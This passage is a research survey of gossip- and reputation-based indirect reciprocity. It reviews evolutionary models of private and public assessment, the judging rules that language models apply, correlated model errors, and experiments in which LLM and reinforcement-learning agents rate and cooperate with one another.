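Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, also found that cooperation requires a lot of gossip, although group structure can reduce the effect of transmission errors. In the model of Kawakatsu and colleagues, false reports can help or hurt cooperation, depending on the strength and direction of their bias.

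All this assumes that agents believe anyone they ask, including agents they rate bad. If they asked only their own group, gossip would make each group more uniform but leave the division between groups unchanged. In simulations by Gross and De Dreu, agents that believed the opposite of what their enemies reported usually ended up in two groups.

### Looking twice before judging

In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) kept all judgement private but gave observers more evidence. In the simplest version, "look twice, forgive once", an observer examines two of a donor's acts and rates the donor good unless both acts are bad under the observer's rule.

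Suppose that stern judges start with opinions set by coin toss and misjudge 2% of acts. Each act then has a 50% chance of approval, so an observer condemns both acts a quarter of the time, and 75% of the new opinions are good. Because agents now agree about more recipients, they approve of more acts. The share of good opinions rises to 86% in the next period, then to 93%, 98% and more than 99%. When 2% of attempts to help also failed and *b* was five times *c*, Michel-Mata and colleagues found that cooperation was stable at over 99.8%.

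Pooling observations helps only if observers are lenient. If they require both of two acts to be good, the same calculation leaves only about a third of opinions good, which is worse than judging by a single act. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that strict pooling did worse than single observations however many acts were pooled.

Lenient pooling should also dissolve exclusive groups, as long as observers occasionally make independent errors. The calculation below applies Michel-Mata and colleagues' assumptions to two equal groups of stern judges, a case they did not report. Each look at an outsider's act has a 2% chance of a mistaken approval, and one approval is enough, so about 4% of outsiders get a good rating in the first period. Some agents then help outsiders, and observers that have made similar mistakes approve. The share of good opinions between the groups grows to 11%, 25%, 46%,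 71% and 89% over the next five periods. Without errors, it would stay at zero because every act of an outsider would look bad.

The method also works when agents use different assessment rules. When some agents used image scoring and others stern judging, cooperation still exceeded 97.5% wherever discriminators took over. This is encouraging for agents from different companies, which may not use the same rule.

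However, lenient pooling cannot establish itself among free riders, because a few newcomers using it would rate some free riders good and help them without getting anything in return. Agents also don't evolve to use all the information they can get, even if it is free. Better-informed agents rate others good more readily, so less-informed agents can sometimes refuse to help them without losing their reputation. The population usually settles on two observations. These must provide separate evidence, because an AI agent learns nothing from reading the same faulty log entry a second time.

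### A public body that publishes one verdict

A public body replaces the opinion matrix with a single published list of reputations. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) models this body as a few assessors who each examine one random act by an agent. They apply the usual assessment rule, but use the recipient's published reputation. If enough of them approve, the body publishes a good reputation for the agent, and otherwise a bad one.

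In simulations with 50 agents, two assessors were typically enough to achieve as much cooperation as a larger body. Stern judging and simple standing worked best when both assessors had to approve. Image scoring worked best when one approval was enough, for much the same reason as in "look twice, forgive once".

Agents that start with private judgement may come to follow such a body because they do better by following it. Under stern judging, a strict body gains its first followers because it rates most agents bad at first, so its followers rarely help others, while half of the other agents still rate the followers good and help them. Cooperation grows only as more agents join. A lenient body makes its first followers help too many agents that don't help them back, and with the error rates in the study it spreads only if *b* is more than about 50 times *c*. Once nearly everyone follows the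 body's list, private judges do worse, because they sometimes refuse to help agents that everybody else rates good.

Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, calculated how much agents would contribute to pay the assessors of a public institution that judges reputations. Without the institution, stern judges lose to free riders and everyone ends up with nothing. With one assessor that errs at rate *e*, each agent gains (*b* − *c*)(1 − *e*) from one turn as donor and one as recipient, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the donor. Each agent would rationally pay any tax up to that amount, which is 4.95 when *b* = 10, *c* = 5 and *e* = 0.01.

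Agents may try to evade the tax, but the body can punish those it catches by publishing a bad reputation for them. Discriminators then have no reason to evade the tax if the chance of detection exceeds the tax as a share of the maximum. The other agents lose nothing by carrying out the punishment, since they only refuse to help.

Bribery is harder to prevent. In the model, an assessor that takes a bribe loses its salary with probability β, so it accepts any bribe worth more than β times that salary. If 100 agents pay a tenth of the maximum tax, the body receives 49.5 per round. A free rider that bribes its way to a permanent good reputation then earns 10 minus 49.5β, while an honest taxpayer earns about 4.46. Bribery therefore pays unless β exceeds 11%. Halving the tax raises this threshold to 21%, because the assessor has less salary to lose.

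A body that keeps a common list of reputations is harder to fund once groups have formed. Kessinger and Plotkin found that groups whose members already agree among themselves would pay less for the list because they would gain less from it. With less funding, the body would be easier to bribe, even though a common list would let the groups cooperate with each other.

### The price of agreement

When agents all rely on a public body's list of reputations, they all act on its mistakes. If observers judge independently and wrongly rate 1% of good agents bad, each good agent loses the help of about one other in a hundred. If the public body makes the same share of mistakes, the average loss is the same, but it falls entirely on one good agent in a hundred, which gets no help from anyone until its next turn as a donor.

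Adding assessors reduces some mistakes but can increase others. If each assessor errs independently 1% of the time, a pair that must both approve will wrongly condemn about 2% of deserving donors, but will clear only one in 10,000 donors that refused a good recipient. A majority of three would make each mistake in about three of 10,000 cases.

A shared list can also make free riding easier, because a single false or purchased entry is enough for a free rider to get help from everybody. Under private assessment, the free rider has to mislead observers one by one.

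*Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations* (Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which agents combine their own experience with what others report. When agents gave priority to public information and sorted others into friends and enemies, cooperation rose, defectors invaded, the population broke apart, and the cycle began again. Relying on private information reduced polarisation and invasions but also limited cooperation. Populations became prosperous and stable only when agents followed their own past experience or the recommendations of friends, and treated none as enemies.

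## Which judging rules language models apply

These repairs all assume that the agents have been given an assessment rule. A company might instead pass its agent's log to a language model and ask whether another agent behaved well. The model's training then determines the rule, even if nobody at the company has thought about it. Exclusive groups are a risk if the model rates refusing to help bad recipients as good and helping them as bad, as stern judging does. If it rates all help as good, as image scoring and simple standing do, such groups should not last among agents that see every act.

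### Extracting a rule from a model

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested 21 language models, the newest from early 2025. Each prompt described a donor who either helped a recipient or refused, and gave the model's previous opinion of the recipient as good or bad. The model then had to judge the donor as "good" or "bad".

Five templates, 16 names and nine contexts, such as a request for money, produced 43,200 prompts, with 10,800 for each of the four combinations of act and recipient's reputation. A model's rule consists of its shares of "good" verdicts in these four situations, so it can lie anywhere between the pure rules.

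The prompts didn't include the donor's earlier reputation, so the test can't distinguish stern judging from L4 or judging (L8), even though L4 tends to reunite large populations and L8 can divide them into many groups.

### Good recipients and bad ones

The table compares some of the models with three pure rules. Each number is the percentage of donors rated good.

| Rule or model | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
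|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Image scoring* | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| *Simple standing* | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| *Stern judging* | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 0 | 96 | 14 |
| Phi-4 | 100 | 3 | 100 | 53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 15 | 100 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 100 | 69 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100 | 3 | 84 | 68 |
| Grok 2 | 100 | 0 | 72 | 51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 3 | 62 | 70 |
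| Gemma 2 27B | 96 | 0 | 46 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 2 | 27 | 83 |

Nearly all the models approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing to help one. The clearest exception was Llama 2 7B, an old, small model that approved of almost everything. The models disagreed more about bad recipients, with approval of refusing to help them ranging from 1% to 84%.

Fifteen of the 21 models approved at least 95% of the time when someone helped a bad recipient. All of these except Llama 2 7B fell between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Gemma 2 27B leaned towards shunning, which approves only of helping good recipients.

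In most model families, newer or larger models were closer to the simple standing rule. Approval of refusing to help a bad recipient rose from 31% in GPT-3.5 Turbo to 69% in GPT-4o, and from 14% in Claude 3.5 Haiku to 62% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Llama models showed no such trend. A company that upgrades its model may change its agents' judging rule without meaning to.

### Cooperation under the extracted rules

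Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 agents that all adopt the verdicts of one model. The agents could help everyone, help nobody or help only those they rated good, and they tended to copy whoever earned more. The benefit *b* was five times the cost *c*, and each kind of error occurred 1% of the time. Under public assessment, the share of interactions that ended in help was about 0.96 for stern judging, 0.75 for simple standing, 0.51 for image scoring and 0.24 for shunning. Among the extracted rules, only Llama 3.3 70B's came near the maximum. GPT-4o's rule was close to simple standing but did worse than that similarity suggests, because it sometimes excused donors that refused to help good recipients.

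Private assessment reversed the order. Cooperation fell to nearly zero under the Llama 3.3 rule but stayed moderate under rules close to image scoring, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's, because image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation. The newer models' shift towards simple standing therefore helps cooperation under public assessment but harms it under private assessment.

Disorder and free riding are enough to explain the collapse under private assessment, and it does not show that the agents had split into groups. The study's equations treat two observers' opinions of an agent as independent given the agent's strategy, so exclusive groups, which require correlated opinions, can't appear in the model. The same assumption puts simple standing at a disadvantage, since Murase and Hilbe found that opinions under this rule stay strongly correlated if all 100 agents see every act.

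A rough estimate suggests that the Llama 3.3 rule is too inconsistent to produce exclusive groups. Averaged over the four situations, the model departed from stern judging in about 12% of its verdicts. If each observer departs from the rule on different occasions, the departures act like assessment errors, and a population of 100 with a 10% error rate has almost no group structure. If all observers depart from it on the same occasions, about a quarter of the donors that help a disputed recipient earn everyone's approval. Each such verdict ends a disagreement about a donor, so the population should come to agree.

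Pires and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. The variation in their results therefore comes mainly from differences between prompts. A company could get a model to apply a rule more consistently by always describing the same kind of request in the same words.

### Newer models and more background

In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro between September and December 2025. They used a three-player game in which each player can pay into a common pool that grows and is then shared equally. They gave the models the reputations of all three players and asked whether one player's action was acceptable. They called the actions "X" and "Y" to avoid loaded words, and repeated each case 50 times.

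With only this basic information, both models came close to image scoring. They approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing in almost every case, even though their instructions were to consider how an action treats players of different status.

Another version of the prompt summarised what the leading eight rules have in common. A further version explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and that withholding help could be an acceptable sanction. With either addition, the models more often approved of refusing to contribute when both other players were bad, and less often approved of a good player that contributed in that case. The summary of the leading eight contained nothing against helping bad players, so the models went beyond it.

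This is a move from image scoring towards stern judging. A developer who explains the theory of reputation to its agents may therefore push them towards the one rule that can split a population in two. The move was incomplete, because when only one of the other two players was bad, the models approved of refusing to contribute in only a minority of cases. Wei and colleagues show that cooperation in this game is stable only if good players refuse in that situation. The models' reluctance is understandable, since refusing also harms the good player.

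Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on models released in 2026. *SODE* (2026), a related benchmark, examines how models act on a reputation score they are given, and reports that reasoning models distinguish more sharply between high and low scores than instruction-tuned ones. Another, *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), examines whether models can predict when people will sanction a norm violation. Neither shows how a model would judge a donor that helps a bad recipient.

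Anagnou and Salge (2026) argue in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that the behaviour of a collective can't be inferred from the characteristics of its members, which is a more general limit on tests of single models. They call a regularity a norm only if the members maintain it by reacting to one another. A model's tendency to approve of help may come from its training, and it may change once agents act on one another's judgements.

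### How instructions change the rule

Pires and colleagues tested how adding one of four instructions to their prompts affected four models. For "motivation", they told the model that its opinion could affect whether others help and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. For "signalling", they asked whether its opinion clearly rewarded cooperation and discouraged refusal. For "empathising", they asked what it would have done in the donor's place, and for "universalisation", what would happen if everyone judged as it did. The table gives the percentage of donors that each of two models rated good.

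| Instruction | Gemini 1.5 Pro, donor helps a bad recipient | Gemini 1.5 Pro, donor refuses a bad recipient | Phi-4, donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 70 | 53 |
| Motivation | 87 | 44 | 48 |
| Signalling | 64 | 30 | 37 |
| Empathising | 61 | 68 | 84 |
| Universalisation | 47 | 43 | 47 |

Phi-4 approved of almost all help, whatever the instruction. Telling models to maximise cooperation moved them towards image scoring, which suits private assessment better than the alternatives. Wei and colleagues also named cooperation as the aim in the background they supplied, but their models moved away from image scoring, probably because the background also mentioned free riders and justified sanctions. Two companies that both ask their agents to promote cooperation could therefore end up with different rules.

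Changing the prompt affected some models' judgements much more than others'. Qwen 2.5 7B's judgements barely changed. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to imagine that everyone judged as it did, it approved of only 2% of donors that helped a good recipient, down from 85%. Agents that followed those judgements would soon refuse to help nearly everyone.

None of the four instructions produced stern judging. They describe aims and points of view, and Wei and colleagues offered their summary of the leading eight only as "non-binding inspiration". The simplest way for companies to give all their agents the same rule would be to state it in the prompt and require the agents to follow it, but neither study shows how reliably a model would comply.

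### Verdicts that change with the wording

The models' inconsistency matters as much as their average rule, because two observers may read different descriptions of the same act. Pires and colleagues found that changing the gender or apparent home region of the people involved changed the average share of good verdicts by up to nearly ten percentage points. The context of the request had a larger effect. Models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient when the prompt named a concrete need and the costs and benefits of helping than when it described an unspecified request. If one agent sees the log entry "C asked for help" and another sees "C asked for money to eat", they could reach opposite verdicts on the same refusal.

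Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to judge, especially when the donor had refused to help. An agent using such a model would in effect miss many refusals to help and keep its old opinion of the donor.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how often verdicts change on harder moral questions. They gave four models 2,939 everyday conflicts from an online forum. When asked the same question again, the models changed their verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases. Small edits to the text changed 7.5% of verdicts, hardly more than repetition alone, but retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Changing the format of the question had an even larger effect. The effect of point of view could matter for agents that rely on reports from others, since a donor and the recipient it refused will tell the story differently.

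These four models are now old, but newer results show a similar pattern. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), three frontier models changed fewer than 9% of their clinical decisions when the question was paraphrased, compared with 3% when it was repeated. *Framing Matters* (2026) reports that value-laden narration changed decisions about 21 percentage points more often than a neutral paraphrase did.

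A plain log entry about who helped whom should be easier to judge than a family quarrel. In the study by Pires and colleagues, 19 of the 21 models approved of helping a good recipient almost every time. But if observers err independently, an error rate of a few per cent would still be enough to make groups of stern judges less distinct in a population of 100 agents.

### When models make the same mistakes

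Language models tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

Researchers usually express the overlap between two models' errors as a correlation, which is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56 on one dataset and 0.60 on another. On the first dataset, the average correlation between frontier models and smaller open-weight models was only 0.07.

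Using models from different families reduces shared errors only partly, if at all. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 judge configurations on product labelling and reports an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between frontier models from the same provider and those from different providers.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models err together. If both err at rate *e* and their errors have correlation ρ, they are both wrong with probability *e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*). It follows that exactly one of them is wrong with probability

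2*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − ρ).

Only these one-sided errors create disagreement. With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, close to the figures for the three frontier models, they occur in 6.5% of cases. If errors were independent, the share would be 14.7%.

Using this probability in the earlier calculation for stern judging shows how much shared errors help groups survive. The table gives the typical agreement between two observers in a population of 100, ignoring its sign. Values near 1 mean the population is united or clearly divided. If observers formed their opinions by coin toss, the value would be 0.10.

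| Assessment error rate | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.56 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1 |

With a correlation of 0.56, groups can survive a little over twice the error rate. This modest increase would not produce clear groups among 100 agents that misjudge several per cent of acts. Correlations near 1 would make a large difference, but they probably require exact copies of a model that read the same text. When Hossain and colleagues trained one model twice with different random seeds, the two versions' errors had a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.39.

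None of these correlations come from judgements of who helped whom. The closest evidence is about moral questions in general. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 such questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. The models agreed with one another 91% of the time, only slightly more than human annotators, who agreed with one another 88% of the time.

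Exact copies could create a milder division, in which agents help copies of their own model more often but not exclusively. Suppose that half of a population of stern judges are copies of one model, the other half are copies of another, and each half reads its own shared log. Copies of the same model always hold the same opinions, so they approve of one another's acts except when they all misread one. The two models make different mistakes, so their opinions drift apart until they agree about only half of the agents on average. With an error rate of one in ten, each agent would then help about 90% of the copies of its own model and about half of the other agents, without any preference for its own model.

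Pooling several judgements also corrects fewer errors when the judges share mistakes. According to a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ carry as much information as *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6.

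If a public body has three assessors that each err 1% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 between their errors would raise the majority's mistakes from about three in 10,000 cases to at least 56. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. Adding a smaller open-weight model to a panel of frontier models makes the members' errors more independent, but the smaller model also errs more often. In the first dataset that Hossain and colleagues used, the three frontier models were right 92% of the time on average and the open-weight ones 66%.

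## What happens when language-model agents rate one another

A verdict on a made-up case affects nobody, but when agents act on one another's verdicts, a bad rating can lead others to refuse an agent help and can change how that agent treats others in turn. Since 2024, several experiments have had language models both act and judge one another. Most of the researchers wanted to know whether reputation makes such agents cooperate, so they measured how often agents helped. That measure can't by itself show whether the agents formed exclusive groups.

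*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment in which 12 agents played 12 rounds of a donation game. The six agents that earned the most survived, and six new ones wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. Selection may not be the reason, because a model that rewrites a strategy may make it more or less generous even if nobody selects for generosity. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out, so it adds a condition without selection to a similar experiment.

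### Public gossip

Vallinder and Hughes gave their agents central access to information about others' dealings. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu and colleagues removed this access. Their system, ALIGN, pairs agents that never meet again, and only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did. The recipient then posts a message about it in one of five tones, from positive to negative, and every agent can read all the messages. A donor consults this public log and its own experience before it acts. Zhu and colleagues instructed all agents to pursue their own long-term interest.

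The best policy for a self-interested agent depends on how long the game lasts and whether agents hear about strangers. If everyone knows which round is last, nobody gains by helping in it, so nobody gains by helping in the round before, and so on back to the first. If the game has no known end but agents hear nothing about strangers, refusing is again the only stable policy. With no known end, public gossip can sustain cooperation if agents value a payoff one round later at no less than *c*/*b* of the same payoff now. Zhu and colleagues set the weight on next-round payoffs at 0.99. Universal refusal is still stable under these conditions, so the theory does not predict whether agents will cooperate or refuse.

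They tested eight models, with five runs each. The table shows how often donors helped when the game had no known end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

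The comparison somewhat favors gossip, because agents without it know nothing about the strangers they meet. Still, all eight models helped more often with gossip, even without a central body to issue verdicts, and four of them went from never helping to helping at least 94% of the time.

Qwen3's average of 69%, near the bottom of the table, probably combines populations in which nearly everyone helped with others in which hardly anyone did. Its standard error over five runs is 24 percentage points, which is close to the maximum possible and is what we would expect if some runs ended near 100% and the others near zero. Gemini's figures show a similar spread. The averages alone could also suggest a divided population, since two groups of 80% and 20% would help in about two thirds of meetings, but that would not explain the large variation between runs.

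Most models praised donors who helped. When a donor refused, the reasoning models mainly criticised it, while the chat models mostly posted neutral comments. The reasoning models also followed the incentives more closely. If the agents knew when the game would end, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even with gossip, whereas some of the chat models helped often.

### False reports and signals without a meaning

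Zhu and colleagues then added agents that tried to exploit the others. In one test, a single agent never helped and never posted a message, and the others increasingly refused to help it as reports of its conduct accumulated. In another, two agents never helped but praised each other and posted false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than these two because they compared the public messages with their own experience and discounted the false ones.

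These attackers are a poor model of an exclusive group because they praised each other but helped nobody, so each had a record of refusals from every partner it met. Members of an exclusive group have good records with one another, and an agent that checks its friends' reports against its own experience will find those reports accurate.

A further test replaced the messages with a single bit, 0 or 1. When the agents weren't told that 1 was the positive signal, cooperation dropped sharply. Even when they were told, several language models cooperated less than they did with full messages. In the classic models of reputation, everyone already knows what a good mark means, but agents from different companies would first have to agree on that meaning.

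### Why a recipient's report differs from a bystander's

In ALIGN, the recipient is the only witness apart from the donor itself. This makes exclusive groups much less likely, even if the agents use stern judging. To see why, replace the observer *o* in the formula for stern judging with the recipient *r*:

σ′(r, d) = σ(r, r) × σ(d, r).

Under stern judging, an agent rates itself good once it has acted as a donor, so σ(r, r) is +1. As a recipient, it then rates a donor who helps it as good and one who refuses as bad. Simple standing, L4 and judging (L8) treat dealings with a good recipient in the same way. Under any of these rules, an agent that rates itself good therefore reports on its donors exactly as image scoring would.

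If all agents adopt these reports as their own opinions, every row of the opinion matrix is the same and the population can't split. But this brings back an old weakness of image scoring, because a free rider can damage the reputation of any donor that refuses it. The test with the silent free rider avoids this problem because that agent posts no complaints. The two colluders did complain, and the other agents had to work out that the complaints were worthless.

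Stern judging splits a population because bystanders judge a refusal by their own opinion of the recipient. A system in which many agents watch each transaction could therefore split, even though one in which recipients file reports would not. In most of the other experiments, too, agents mainly rate partners they have dealt with themselves.

### Agents that choose their partners

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, gave agents more control over whom they deal with. Each of the 20 agents in their system, RepuNet, keeps its own rating of every agent it knows about, consisting of a short description and a score from −1 to +1. It also rates itself. After an encounter, an agent updates its ratings, decides whether to keep a link to its partner, and may share its opinion with another agent. The listener revises its own rating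 and can cut a link as a result, but it cannot form a link to an agent it has never met, so gossip cannot start a relationship.

The agents ran on GPT-4o mini. Some had instructions to care about collective welfare and others to look after themselves. They played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. They also decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and made investments that a partner could share as agreed or keep. The next table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

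| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Ratings without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without ratings | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Cooperation hardly fell when agents could no longer gossip and had to rely on their own past interactions. Much of the effect may therefore come from direct reciprocity, in which agents reward partners that treated them well, rather than from reputation as this literature defines it. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive, and agents talked more about those with good reputations.

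Ren and colleagues report that agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and those with bad reputations became isolated. Their evidence is a set of network pictures from one of the five runs. In the investment game, the cluster eventually included all the agents with good reputations. This looks more like one united population with outcasts than several exclusive groups.

It is harder to tell whether the outcasts deserved to be excluded. Cooperation and good reputation were clearly correlated in all three scenarios, but some agents may have been exceptions. The pictures colour agents by reputation, not conduct, so a cooperative agent with an undeserved bad reputation would look just like a defector. Such an agent would also find it hard to recover, because it needs encounters to improve its ratings and has fewer of them as others cut their links to it.

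The high cooperation rates do not rule out a split either, because they cover only the meetings that took place, and agents in RepuNet can choose their partners. Suppose that 20 agents form two groups of ten, always cooperate within their group and never meet anyone outside it. The measured cooperation rate would be 100%, but if the same agents met at random and still cooperated only within their groups, it would be 47%. In the energy-saving scenario, a split could not show in the agents' main decision, because joining the programme benefits everyone and an agent can't limit the benefit to its friends.

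### Shared records and separate verdicts

Reputation looks much weaker when compared with other ways of getting agents to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six model configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games in which self-interest conflicts with the common good. Without any mechanism to encourage cooperation, all but GPT-4o defected nearly all the time.

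In the reputation condition, agents changed partners every round and saw what each new partner had done in the last three rounds. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. An extended version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, and how those agents' own earlier partners had behaved. The table compares average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

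| Condition | What agents can do | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Play once | 0.07 |
| Reputation, extended history | See a partner's record and those of its earlier partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation, basic history | See a partner's record | 0.32 |
| Repetition | Play repeatedly with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediation | Let a third party choose for them, under a plan they know | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.80 |

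Tewolde and colleagues had not expected such large differences, because they had proved that repetition, mediation, contracts and reputation with extended history can all sustain full cooperation among rational agents. Simple strategies, such as cooperating until somebody defects, are enough.

Early defection was part of the problem. In two of the games, the models other than Gemini defected 50% to 100% of the time in the first round, when no agent had a record yet. This gave many agents a bad record from the start, and the models then defected against partners that had just defected in 80% to 100% of cases. Cooperating also did little to earn cooperation in return, since the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Agents lack a history only at the beginning, so this difference may partly reflect a general decline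 in cooperation as the game went on.

The models' stated reasons fit this pattern. In the reputation condition, 58% of their explanations mentioned uncertainty about what others intended or would do, a higher share than in any other condition. Reciprocity appeared occasionally when agents met the same partner repeatedly, but not when they had to judge a partner by how it had treated others.

Average payoffs fell for all six models when they saw the extended history, even though it contains what an agent needs to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one. The drop is small compared with the variation across the four games, so the safest reading is that more history brought no visible benefit. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, results were also better with shorter histories. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories badly, and note that people, too,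 often judge others by their acts alone.

Cooperation under reputation was higher when the game was more likely to end soon. This is harder to explain, because a good reputation is then worth less, and it casts doubt on whether the models were treating reputation as an investment.

In *CoopEval*, all the agents see the same accurate record, but different models draw different conclusions from it, which comes close to one source of private disagreement. Lasting groups are less likely, however, because agents that draw the same conclusions can't disagree, and because the record covers only three rounds, so old conflicts drop out of it. Under stern judging, groups last because each new opinion builds on stored opinions that go back to the start.

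The low scores also don't directly contradict ALIGN, whose agents read explicit praise and criticism, played a single kind of game in the main test and had a much longer future to consider. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, though the poor results with one-bit signals suggest that explicit judgements help. It is also unknown whether reputation would do better once companies switched to more successful models. Tewolde and colleagues simulated such switching for the other three mechanisms and found cooperation in 90% to 100% of cases. They could not do the same for reputation, because an agent's payoff there depends on a changing series of partners rather than fixed match-ups.

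### Agents that learn from rewards

Other researchers use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. These agents are not language models, but their opinions can differ in ways closer to what the theory describes.

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained 15 agents on a prisoner's dilemma. In every round, the agents sit at random at three tables of five, and each cooperates with or defects against its whole table. An observer gives a good mark to anyone who cooperates, but gives a bad mark to a defector only if the observer itself cooperated, so two agents at the same table can judge the same act differently. Agents then average their opinions with those of others within a certain distance. Cooperation in this game reached about 95% at every distance Wu and Silva tested, compared with almost none without reputation.

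That figure is due in large part to the reward. Each agent receives its payoff from the game plus a bonus equal to its average reputation, between −1 and +1. Defecting always earns 1 more in the game, but among cooperators it can eventually lower the bonus by 2. An agent therefore has a reason to cooperate even if nobody treats agents with bad reputations any differently, whereas in the donation game a good reputation helps an agent only because others act on it.

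The design also makes it hard for exclusive groups to form. An agent that shares a table with two friends and two enemies must treat them all alike, so it can't help only its own side. And averaging brings opinions closer together whenever members of different groups are within reach of each other.

In a second game, ten agents gather apples that grow back only if some remain, and they can temporarily remove one another from play. Without reputation, the agents exhausted the supply and collected about 50 apples each, compared with more than 110 with reputation. Sharing opinions with everyone produced the largest harvest but also the least equal one, since it concentrated the losses on a few agents, as a public list of reputations does. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a poor reputation becomes a target for all the others and has little chance to recover. Local sharing kept most of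 the gain without this inequality.

Wu and Silva fixed the judging rule in advance, whereas Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let ten agents learn their own. Each agent keeps private ratings of the others, combines them with its network neighbours' ratings, and updates its rating of a partner after they meet. The only reward comes from the game, although training also pushes each agent's ratings towards the average of its neighbours'. The agents learned to cooperate in the donation game on all three types of network tested. Cooperation fell markedly without gossip and never developed when agents could not use their own experience.

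When every agent was a neighbour of every other, all ten learned the same odd pattern of behaviour. They tended to defect against partners they had recently cooperated with, and to cooperate after mutual defection. In a network with a few highly connected agents, those agents behaved much the same way, while agents with few neighbours were generally more cooperative. Agents could also interpret the same rating differently, so 0.7 might count as good for one and not for another.

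This matters for AI agents that keep learning after deployment, because even if a company installs the same software everywhere, agents in different positions may come to judge by different standards and so disagree even when none of them makes an error. However, Song and colleagues describe each agent's pattern by how it responds to its last two encounters with the same partner. This shows how the agent treats its own partners, but not how it judges their behaviour towards others, which stern judging and image scoring assess differently.

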